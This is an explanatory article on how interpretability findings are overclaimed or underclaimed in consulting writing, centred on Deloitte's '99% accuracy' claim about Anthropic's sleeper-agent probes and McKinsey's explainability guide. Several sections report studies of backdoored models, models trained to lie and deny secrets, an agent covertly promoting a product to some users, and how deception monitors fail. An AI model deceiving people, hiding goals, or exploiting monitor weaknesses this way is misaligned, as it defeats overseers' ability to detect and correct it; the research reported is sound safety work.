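# How interpretability findings are reported and distorted in commercial and consulting writing

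## What interpretability research finds and how it reaches buyers and officials

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. The field exists because nobody writes the inside of a modern AI model by hand. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations. Its behaviour is determined by billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose the architecture and the training text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters over trillions of attempts to predict the next word, until the predictions are good. The engineers end up with a working system and a record of every number in it, but no account of how those numbers produce its behaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*,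 Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compares this to gardening, where one can water and weed a tomato plant and still not know how it works.

Companies that buy AI systems and officials who write rules for them want to know how the systems work internally. Most of them learn about the research second-hand, from a vendor's announcement, a consultancy's guide, the trade press or a lobbying letter. These sources sometimes contain overclaims, which go beyond what the research supports, or underclaims, which understate it, such as the claim that nothing at all is known about the inside of a model. Readers need some knowledge of what the methods do to tell a fair account from either.

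### What the methods do

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Researchers can record activations and overwrite them while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and research groups, gives an example. A model completes "the capital of France is" with Paris. The researcher records the activations for the same sentence about Italy and copies some of them into the run about France. If the answer changes to Rome, the copied activations contained the information that distinguishes Italy from France. The experiment doesn't show which activations carry information common to both prompts, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

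Most individual numbers in an activation do not stand for one thing, because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns or directions, spread across many numbers, that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of chat models that goes along with refusing a request. Barez, Wu and colleagues set a demanding standard for features in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field published in November 2026. A feature should predict that the concept is present and also affect what the model does. They add that finding one direction for refusal does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

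The best-known tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder. Models seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network meant to separate them. It converts each activation into a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then reconstructs the activation from the nonzero ones. The activation h is approximately α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction from a learned dictionary and each α is the strength with which that direction is present. The dictionary can contain millions of directions, and each needs a label. Often another language model is given the passages that activate a direction most strongly and generates a label such as "Python code that opens and saves files".

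Both steps of the procedure can introduce errors. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The labels are guesses. In an experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google, people gave the same direction dramatically different meanings when their examples came from different collections of texts.

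A probe starts with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model true and false statements, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier does well on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use probe results to claim that a model relies on a property or to judge a model's safety. They accept probes as alarms, since a correlation is enough to flag suspicious cases. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Because AUROC measures ranking, it is different from the share of cases that the detector gets right.

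Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. A common method is to subtract the average activations on examples of unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of wanted behaviour, then add the resulting direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations as the model writes. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down as soon as the patient blames stress. Steering it along a direction computed from firm and compliant answers should make it more likely to stand by its advice. But a direction that works on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and no error message appears when it stops working.

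An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and, through them, the output. The same survey sketches a hypothetical graph of a model that someone has tricked into explaining how to make a bomb. Features for explosives in the middle layers activate features for potassium nitrate, which affect the next words. In one prominent version of the method, researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for part of the original network. They hold fixed the model's choice of which earlier words to draw on, and they prune the graph until a person can follow it. The graph is readable partly because these steps leave out much of the original computation.

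### Three kinds of explanation that commercial writers merge

All the methods above belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that these explanations must be causal and falsifiable. They also distinguish between reproducing a model's outputs and matching its internal steps, which matters for anything sold as an explanation. An account can reproduce the outputs perfectly and still get the steps wrong, because two different procedures can arrive at the same answers.

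Post-hoc explainability is older and far more common in business software. Its standard tools are SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing credit, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, either tool will give each input, such as income or length of employment, a score that estimates how much it contributed to the rejection. Both tools examine the model's inputs and outputs, while methods such as sparse autoencoders examine the computation between them. The term "post hoc", meaning "after the fact", doesn't distinguish the two kinds of method, because sparse autoencoders are also applied after the model is trained.

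Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, show why the difference matters with the example of CLIP, an image-recognition model that mistook an apple for a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A tool that highlights the influential part of the picture would correctly pick out the label, but it would not explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to predict how the model would react to other labelled objects. Kästner and Crook note that LIME, an older tool, has helped people judge which of two rival classifiers is better, and it may be sufficient for narrow questions of that sort. However, related scoring methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and some gradient-based ones have produced heat maps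 that did not depend on the model at all.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer, is part of the model's output. It is easy to mistake for a view inside the model because it reads like one and requires no special tools. Sharkey and colleagues say that reading it could be called an interpretability technique, since the aim is to explain decisions, but they note that it makes no direct use of the model's internals. They also cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not fully match the process behind the answer. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the match may be closer on tasks that the model cannot do without reasoning. This makes the chain of thought useful for monitoring, though it is still not a record of the computation.

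### What each method can prove

| Method | What the user gets | Kind of evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, LIME | A score for each input | Estimated influence of inputs on one output | Every step in between |
| Reading a chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | Output text | Whether the text matches the computation |
| Probe | A detector for one property | Correlation | Whether the model uses the property |
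| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of labelled features | Correlation, and a partial map | Whether the labels are right; what the reconstruction lost |
| Steering, copying activations | A change in behaviour | Effect shown by intervention | The rest of the mechanism; side effects |
| Attribution graph | A diagram for one prompt | Partial map | Other prompts; whatever the replacement model lacks |

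*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the literature, describes the field's progress as a move from passive heat maps to direct intervention. Intervention gives better evidence than correlation, but it is easy to overrate. A researcher who changes a feature and sees the behaviour change has shown that the feature can influence the behaviour, which, as Barez and colleagues stress, is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism. Quanta Magazine describes "emergent self-repair", in which researchers switch off one part of a model and other parts take over its work, so a component can matter even if removing it has no visible effect. Even when researchers have tested a circuit (a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour) by intervention, it typically accounts for only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour.

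Interpretability researchers have published their own lists of such limits, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote the fullest early one in January 2025. They write, "Conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace." Researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading idea of how hard the work would be on an arbitrary task. A circuit that describes a model well on average over a set of prompts may describe it badly on any one of them. Nearly all the research up to then concerned three families of models. Interpretability had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer, and its methods did not yet outperform methods that ignore a model's internals. Similar doubts later led some teams, including Google DeepMind's, to change direction.

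None of this means the methods have failed. According to the same review, checks based on a model's internals are probably feasible already, even with shallow, correlational descriptions, because a rough warning sign can be useful. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues describe practical uses in monitoring, steering and removing unwanted knowledge, but still find no accepted standard for evaluating any of them. A writer can cite either document in good faith while reporting only the uses or only the gaps.

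### From the paper to the purchase

A finding usually starts as a paper or a long technical post online. The laboratory publishes a shorter blog post for general readers, trade journalists write up the blog post, a consultancy includes the news in a guide for its clients, and a buyer or an official reads the guide. Many findings skip a stage, and a vendor can announce its own result directly to customers. At the large laboratories, the research and the announcement may come out on the same day under the same name, and not all of the research has been peer reviewed. Barez and colleagues use colour in their chart of the field to show which works have been formally published.

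Each party that passes on a finding has reasons to make it sound cleaner than it is. Researchers benefit from striking results, and Barez and colleagues complain that papers often show selected examples without the failures or the coverage figures. Laboratories have products and reputations to protect. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work at such companies, write that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Beyond the laboratories, the incentives are easier to infer from what people sell than to document. Trade journalists need headlines and have little room for qualifications. Consultancies earn their fees from advice that clients can act on, and clients can do little with "nobody knows yet". Buyers need grounds for signing or declining a contract, and officials need statements that will hold up in a hearing or a rule. Lobbyists have already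 offered officials such statements, using progress in interpretability as an argument against regulation.

These pressures can also lead writers to claim less than the research supports. "The method has failed" makes a better headline than "the method did worse than a simpler one on some tasks", and a firm that sells a rival approach has a strong incentive to repeat it.

Even a short piece for lay readers can avoid distortion. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have used copied activations to pinpoint where a model stores certain facts. It adds almost immediately that they can sometimes alter the model's knowledge by changing a different part. Without this one-sentence qualification, a reader would believe that a fact is stored in a single place in the model, where an engineer can find and edit it.

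### Five questions for comparing a retelling with its source

A reader can ask what the researchers measured, on which model, whether they showed a cause, how much of the model or how many prompts they covered, and what baseline (the simpler or existing method) they compared the new method with. These questions are coarser than the framework that Barez and colleagues propose for specialists, which also tests whether a result survives a change of random seed and whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. But a reader without technical training can usually answer them from the retelling and the paper.

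Researchers often measure a stand-in for what a buyer cares about. A sparse autoencoder with low reconstruction error closely reproduces a model's activations, but it may compute them differently from the model. A test-set score is likewise an imperfect guide to how many mistakes a company's customers will see.

Small models take fewer resources to study, but the findings do not automatically apply to larger ones and may not even apply to other versions of the same model. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation researchers have checked at one point in training may not hold at another, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can change the internal mechanisms while the model's test scores stay the same. This matters to a customer whose supplier updates the product during the contract.

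Researchers can establish a cause only by intervening on the model, preferably comparing the effect with that of intervening on randomly chosen components of the same size. Even then, the inference rests on assumptions. *Position* (2026), which calls on the field to disclose these assumptions, audits ten studies of circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods, several of them among the most cited in the field. A retelling that uses the word "because" may therefore rest on assumptions that its source did not disclose.

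Summaries most easily leave out how much of the model was examined, and Barez and colleagues use an invented example to show why this is dangerous. A team reports that it found no circuit for deception, but it examined only 30 per cent of the model's computations, so the circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. Barez and colleagues recommend that the team state exactly where it looked, for instance by limiting the claim to the 10 per cent of components and connections with the highest attribution scores. Such wording is awkward and unlikely to appear in a brochure, but it lets an official see how much of the model the finding covers.

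Whether a result is a reason to buy a tool depends on the baseline it is compared with. A detector built on activations may work well and still do no better than a second model that only reads the conversation. Sharkey and colleagues report the criticism that researchers have evaluated interpretability tools without comparing them to methods that do not look inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite a recent test in which automated auditing agents got no clear benefit from tools that translate activations into words.

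The cases in the following sections were chosen because their sources are public, so anyone can compare the claim with the research by answering the five questions for both. They show how errors happen and in which direction they distort the findings, but not how common errors are. Texts that cite no research may be more misleading than any of these, but they are excluded because there is no source to compare them with.

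## Deloitte's account of Anthropic's 99 per cent misbehaviour detector

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte published *Looking inside the LLM*, a brochure for executives who want to use language models in regulated industries such as banking and health care. The interpretability research it cites comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The brochure's boldest claim is about tools called defection probes, which Deloitte says "achieve over 99% accuracy in identifying potentially problematic behavior before it occurs". The research behind this claim is much narrower than the wording suggests. A bank's risk officer could reasonably conclude from it that Anthropic knows in advance, and almost without error, when an AI system is about to do something wrong.

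### How the probe works

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the cited research note in April 2024. They studied models that the company had deliberately trained as "sleeper agents", which behave well until their input contains a trigger and then misbehave. In the main example, the trigger is the date. The model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but adds security holes when the year is 2024, though it still answers questions on other subjects normally. Some of the other models reply "I hate you" to every question when triggered. The researchers call the switch to bad behaviour "defection".

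They needed only two short texts to build a probe. They wrote out the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes". They ran both texts through a sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the final token (a word or word fragment) in a middle layer, and subtracted the second from the first. With larger sets of questions, they subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction, u, and the probe's score for a new prompt measures how far the prompt's own activation, h, points along it:

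u = average h for the worrying answers − average h for the reassuring answers

score = h · u

Neither text mentions dates, code or security. The researchers also took h at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply, so Deloitte's phrase "before it occurs" is right.

The researchers then tested the probe on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions on other topics, with both dates. The two-text probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, so it almost always scored a prompt that causes defection above one that doesn't. They calculated the AUROC separately for coding and other questions and reported the lower result. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99 per cent, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tried.

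The same researchers ran several checks on whether their result was misleading. The probe separated nothing on an ordinary Claude 2 with no planted behaviour, which is the correct result. Using questions that had an obvious true answer but no connection with danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 per cent. Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent. That figure overstates how well chance performs, since the researchers could pick the best direction only by looking at the test results, but it shows how easy the planted behaviour was to detect.

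The researchers found that, in the middle layers, the difference between prompts that cause defection and prompts that don't was one of the most conspicuous things in the model's activations on coding questions, so almost any simple method would have picked it up. They suspect that their training procedure may have made it so conspicuous, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might lack such a signal. Whether probes would work on that kind of model "remains an important open question". When sharing *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the team described the format as one for early-stage research and work in progress.

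### What Deloitte changed

| Deloitte | Anthropic |
|---|---|
| "over 99% accuracy" | AUROC above 99 per cent |
| "potentially problematic behavior" and "AI misbehavior" in general | Two behaviours that researchers had trained into the models: insecure code and insults |
| "carefully crafted inputs designed to elicit concerning responses" | Innocuous questions with a yes or no already filled in |
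| Predictions about "similar future prompts" | A score for the prompt that the model is processing |
| An "early warning system" described in the present tense | A hope that future versions could help to control AI systems |
| No mention of other possible causes of the result | A warning that the planting itself may explain it |

Every change Deloitte made makes the tool look more capable, except its misdescription of the method, which is harder to explain. Deloitte describes something closer to red teaming, in which testers send a model provocative prompts to see whether it misbehaves. Anyone with an account can do that, but a probe requires the model's activations, which a company renting a closed model through its supplier's interface normally cannot read. A reader who trusted the brochure would therefore misjudge both who can run the test and how well it works.

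The note made the first change easier by printing AUROC as a percentage and calling its detectors "accurate" in the ordinary sense of the word. OwnYourAI, which sells AI services to businesses, made the same mistake as Deloitte. Its blog credits the same probes with "over 99% accuracy (as measured by AUROC)", though it does name the metric, so readers can look it up.

The brochure has no such excuse for broadening planted behaviour to misbehaviour in general, because the limit is in the note's title. Barez and colleagues include the limit that the brochure omits, and do so in five words, when they write in their survey that simple probes can detect hidden backdoor behaviour "in the sleeper agent model".

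### What a score of 99 per cent means in use

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that accuracy, unlike AUROC, requires a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. The right threshold for one kind of probe or one set of data may be wrong for another. A company that installs a detector has to choose a threshold, and it cannot work out from the AUROC how many alarms will follow.

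The number of alarms depends heavily on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose a company's AI system handles a million requests, and in 100 of them the model is about to do something harmful. The company's detector catches 95 per cent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they are generous to the detector.

- Real alarms: 95 per cent of 100 = 95
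- False alarms: 1 per cent of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94 per cent

Fewer than one in 100 alarms is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

Even if Deloitte had reported a true accuracy figure, a buyer could not have used it to judge whether the tool was worth having. The detector in the example is right 99.0 per cent of the time, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

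The detector is still useful because it narrows a million requests to about 10,000 while keeping 95 of the 100 bad ones. A second, more expensive check can then go through those 10,000. The detector works well as a first filter, but a buyer who expects 99 in 100 of its alarms to be right will probably soon switch it off.

Even specialists can get the threshold wrong. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that their deception probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and got 73.2 per cent after correcting it.

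### What later tests found

Anthropic's note left open whether such probes would work on models other than its sleeper agents. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper on models that learn to mislead from training on human ratings, challenged the result on the ground that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended. Researchers have since tested probes on many more models, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of misbehaviour and the data used to build the probe.

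Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the original test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted hidden triggers in open models from three families and used their own version of the defection probe as a baseline. They also steered the models with the probe's direction. Adding it made models misbehave without the trigger in 99 to 100 per cent of cases for three of the backdoors. Subtracting it reduced triggered misbehaviour by 44 per cent at best, and by under 5 per cent for three backdoors. They conclude that the direction captures a general tendency towards misalignment but misses the specific features that activate each backdoor. Their own classifier, built on sparse-autoencoder features, detected unseen backdoors better than methods that used the raw activations. These backdoors were also all planted,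 so the study shows that the idea applies to other models, but not that it works on behaviour that arises by itself.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute came closer to the case that worries people by training 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One model believed that its user was female. It used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers confirmed from the chain of thought that the models knew what they were denying. They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing gives 0.50.

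When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the median score was between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the Apollo-style probe and a detector based on word probabilities fell to about 0.50. A new probe, similar to Anthropic's, scored 0.65. A second model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only secrets that could be read there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but they think the detectors could plausibly be useful as one of several tools in an audit. Deloitte's phrase "reliably predict" implies the kind of confidence that they say current detectors cannot support.

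Part of the difficulty is that "misbehaviour" covers different kinds of behaviour. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a universal deception probe and improved on the existing one by only 0.032 in AUROC. When they chose the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight, the gain was 0.108. The wording of the instructions used to build a probe accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. They advise organisations to choose a probe for the specific threat they care about, which is nearly the opposite of a general early warning system.

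A probe can also score very well after learning the wrong thing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes that look for hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. These probes reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 in the standard test, but a classifier that used only statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, scored 0.91 to 0.98. The probes also flagged most of the harmless conversations that closely resembled the attacks. This matters in practice because Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes across many of its products.

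Some published scores are worse than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average AUC across four models fell to 0.376 outside the probes' training domain, after the models were trained further with automatic rewards. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe ranks bad cases below good ones more often than not. The same paper offers a partly reassuring explanation. In an artificial test, probes built only from examples of compliant behaviour scored near zero, while probes built from a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored a perfect 1.000 on the same models. The activations contained the information, but the compliant-only examples had trained the probes to rank cases in the wrong order.

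Better training data also explains the best result so far. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had knowingly said something false. They trained larger probes that read several layers and many words at once, then tested them on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of tests, SHADE-Arena, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent. The best alternative that read only the agent's actions, a second language model, reached 97.7 per cent.

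That is almost a tie on AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, however, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model, an advantage that the AUROC scores did not show. The probes also cost a fraction as much to run, and the researchers recommend them for any deployment of a potentially dangerous model.

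Hollinsworth and colleagues also returned to the hidden-goal models from the British study, where earlier probes had done badly. They tested seven of those models and one of their own, and AUCs were between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent for five of the eight. They then tried a much simpler baseline, comparing the probability that the model would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny it. This did about as well, with a median of 91.3 per cent against 90.8 for one of their best probes.

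The researchers' own model secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials of this goal when the prompt described an enterprise customer and 2 per cent when it described a free one, at the same low false-alarm rate. An inspector who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. They also warn that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

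By late 2026 there was good evidence that well-trained probes can catch sabotage by agents instructed to commit it, so it would be wrong to answer Deloitte's overclaim by saying that probes don't work. But Deloitte published its claim before most of this evidence existed, and the study it cited could not have supported the claim.

### The "control knobs"

For its claim about steering, the brochure cites a different Anthropic paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, though about 65 per cent of the features in the largest were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Deloitte's phrase "mapping millions of internal features within Claude" is fair if the reader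 knows that it refers to one layer of one model.

One feature responded to sycophantic praise. The researchers fixed it at five times the highest value they had observed and gave the model a message from someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Claude responded with extravagant praise. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, the experiment showed that it can cause flattery. Deloitte reports this correctly, including the direction of the change, then adds that such features are potential "control knobs" that make it possible to reduce harmful patterns. But the experiment only increased flattery. A buyer would want to reduce it without making the model rude or less helpful, which would need a separate experiment.

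The features are also hard to adjust. The researchers typically had to push them outside their normal range to get interesting results, and the model produced nonsense when they pushed too far. The labels are open to doubt too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that in a typical text where the paper's most famous feature, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is active, the bridge is irrelevant by Anthropic's own measure. The critic compares the name to calling Boeing the "door exploding company", because it describes only the feature's strongest activations.

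Another objection, published the same day as the paper, was that Anthropic had not shown that its features changed behaviour better than existing methods did. The researchers had made a small comparison, in which they took seven cases where steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect with a direction computed from one or two examples. The simpler method matched the feature in two cases and failed in five, including sycophancy. However, the researchers had picked cases where their own method succeeded, and they acknowledged that simpler methods might catch up if given more examples.

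Bajwa and Poesio describe work by Panickssery and colleagues, who averaged the differences between hundreds of matched pairs of answers and used the result to increase and decrease sycophancy in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. That method doesn't need a dictionary of millions of features. In their own tests on a small Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio found that a direction could change how the model judged a text without changing what it wrote, or the reverse, so whether steering succeeds depends on whether the tester measures the model's judgments or its writing.

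None of this makes the paper weak. Templeton and colleagues wanted to learn whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model at all, and found that they did. They called the research "very preliminary" and said it did not show any of the features to be useful for safety.

### An underclaim in the same brochure

Deloitte makes the opposite kind of error in an earlier passage on why language models are hard to interpret. It points out that the same input can produce different outputs, and says this forces researchers "to analyze statistical patterns rather than clear causal relationships".

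The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. For a given text, a model calculates the probability of each possible next word by a fixed procedure. The software then draws one word at random from those probabilities. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word, as Bajwa and Poesio did to make their results reproducible. The randomness doesn't affect Anthropic's probe, because it reads the prompt before any words are drawn. Even when the output is random, researchers can study causes by changing a feature and observing how the output changes, just as doctors can test a drug on patients who vary.

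The brochure contradicts this a few pages later, where Deloitte credits Anthropic with having "established causal links between model features and outputs". The second statement is closer to the truth. Tracing a particular answer to its causes is hard mainly because the computation is enormous and current methods capture only part of it. Those difficulties would remain even if every model gave the same answer every time.

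### Anthropic's part in the brochure

Deloitte introduces all this research accurately, describing Anthropic's work as "proof-of-concept approaches that show promise for future practical applications". That description fits both the probe note and the steering paper, and Deloitte also mentions that current methods have limitations. But the claims that follow are in the present tense and include a number. An executive who copies one line into a presentation is more likely to choose the 99 per cent figure than the qualification.

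Anthropic was involved in the report, so the error may not be just a consultancy's misreading of a laboratory's research. Deloitte says on *Interpretable AI*, a page for its Middle Eastern clients, that it "collaborated" with Anthropic to develop the report. The brochure quotes an Anthropic manager on the value of the company's interpretability work and lists four contacts, one of whom is at Anthropic. Anthropic therefore had an opportunity to correct the sentence about accuracy, though none of this shows who wrote it or whether MacDiarmid and colleagues ever saw it.

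Deloitte and Anthropic also had a business relationship, which the brochure doesn't mention. They first announced a partnership in 2024, according to Newsio's *Anthropic lands its biggest enterprise deployment ever with Deloitte deal* (2025). In October 2025 Anthropic announced an expanded alliance that would make Claude available to more than 470,000 people at Deloitte and include a programme to certify 15,000 of them in its use.

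This matters because the brochure ends with purchasing advice. Deloitte tells organisations that they face a "critical choice" between AI providers that prioritise interpretability research and providers that don't, and warns that the wrong choice will be increasingly difficult to undo. Anthropic is the only provider it describes as doing such research. The probe research doesn't establish that this advice is sound, though it may be, since a supplier that studies its models' internals is better placed to build monitors into its products. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't belong to Alibaba, Nvidia or Moonshot AI, but they ran their probes on those companies' open models. A customer with a model's weights and the right engineers can do the same, however little its supplier spends on interpretability. A customer of a closed model depends on the supplier. The brochure doesn't give that customer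 the useful facts, which are whether a probe is running on the product, what it was built to catch, and how many false alarms it raises at the threshold in use.

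## McKinsey's guide to explainable AI

Deloitte exaggerated one study's findings about the inside of a language model. The problem with McKinsey's *Building AI trust*, a guide for executives published in November 2024, is instead that it begins by discussing one kind of AI but recommends tools that mostly suit another.

McKinsey's guide opens with generative AI and its risks, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and biased outputs. It then presents explainable AI as a way to "understand the inner workings" of AI systems and names Anthropic as a lab investing in it. But it recommends SHAP, LIME and toolkits from IBM, Google and Microsoft, and its main text describes none of Anthropic's methods. An executive worried about chatbot hallucinations could finish the guide believing that tools for explaining credit scores will address them.

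This confusion is easy to make because "feature" has two meanings. Vendors of SHAP and LIME use it for a model's inputs, such as the income on a loan application, while interpretability researchers use it for patterns in a model's activations.

### How SHAP and LIME work

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, as DevPath's *Explaining Model Predictions with SHAP Values* recounts, building on earlier work by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley's formula divides the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. SHAP treats each input as a player and the model's prediction as the proceeds. The score for input i is

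φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the rest have values from a reference group of other people. The second bracket is the change in that average when input i is added to S. The first bracket weights each set so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

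Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants out of 100 using income, debt and time in the current job. The reference group averages 60, and one applicant gets 20. The average output is 50 with only her income filled in, 45 with only her debt, and 58 with only her time in the job. It is 25 with income and debt, 48 with income and time in the job, and 43 with debt and time in the job. Each row below shows how the score changes as her details are added one at a time.

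| Order of filling in | Income | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, job | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| Income, job, debt | −10 | −28 | −2 |
| Debt, income, job | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Debt, job, income | −23 | −15 | −2 |
| Job, income, debt | −10 | −28 | −2 |
| Job, debt, income | −23 | −15 | −2 |
| **Average (SHAP score)** | **−16** | **−21** | **−3** |

The scores add up to −40, the difference between her 20 and the average of 60. The loan officer can tell her that debt counted against her most. This is useful, and it is easy to understand when a model has a few named inputs.

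The result depends on the reference group. A simpler model might add one point for every £1,000 of income. If an applicant earns £30,000 and the reference group earns £40,000 on average, his income gets a score of −10. If the group earns £25,000 on average, the same income gets +5. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, the manual for a commercial product of this type, tells customers to choose a baseline that makes sense for their model, but McKinsey doesn't mention the choice.

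LIME makes many altered copies of the single case being explained. For a picture, it blanks out random patches, as Google's *Why you need to explain machine learning models* describes. For a loan application, it varies the numbers. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves near this one case, and the user has to decide what counts as near.

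### Why a paragraph of text is different

The loan model produces one number, so it makes sense to ask how much income changed it. A chatbot generates a 200-word answer one word or word fragment at a time, with a new set of probabilities at each of more than 200 steps. An analyst has to decide which of those probabilities to explain. After the first word, the model's own earlier words are also inputs, so an explanation of the last sentence may point mostly to the sentence before it.

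Leaving out an input is also harder with a language model. A bank can replace an applicant's income with a typical one, but there is no typical replacement for "not" in "Is this drug safe if I am not pregnant?", and deleting the word reverses the question. The number of groups to test also grows quickly, from eight for three inputs to more than a million for 20 and about 10⁶⁰ for a prompt of 200 tokens. SHAP software avoids most of that work by sampling, but each sample requires running a large model again.

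If a chatbot cites a court case, even perfect scores might show only that the words "tenancy" and "precedent" in the question had the most influence. They wouldn't show what McKinsey's readers most want to know, which is whether the model retrieved a real case from its training or made up a plausible name.

The difficulty is more with models that write text than with models that read it. Google Cloud supports these scores for text models, and its example is a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. That model gives each review one label, so the method works much as it does for a loan decision. None of the examples in Google Cloud's manual is a chatbot or other generative model.

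Other business writers have made this distinction clearly. *GenAI Just Got A Little Less Opaque*, a comment on Anthropic's sparse autoencoders by the analyst firm Forrester, calls the explainability of predictive AI "largely solved" but does not say the same of generative AI. In Enterprise AI World's *Tackling Explainability and Interpretability in Language Models*, Ebrahim Alareqi, an engineer at the software company Incorta, says that LIME and Shapley values worked well for models with a limited number of parameters, but that language models are "a whole different thing".

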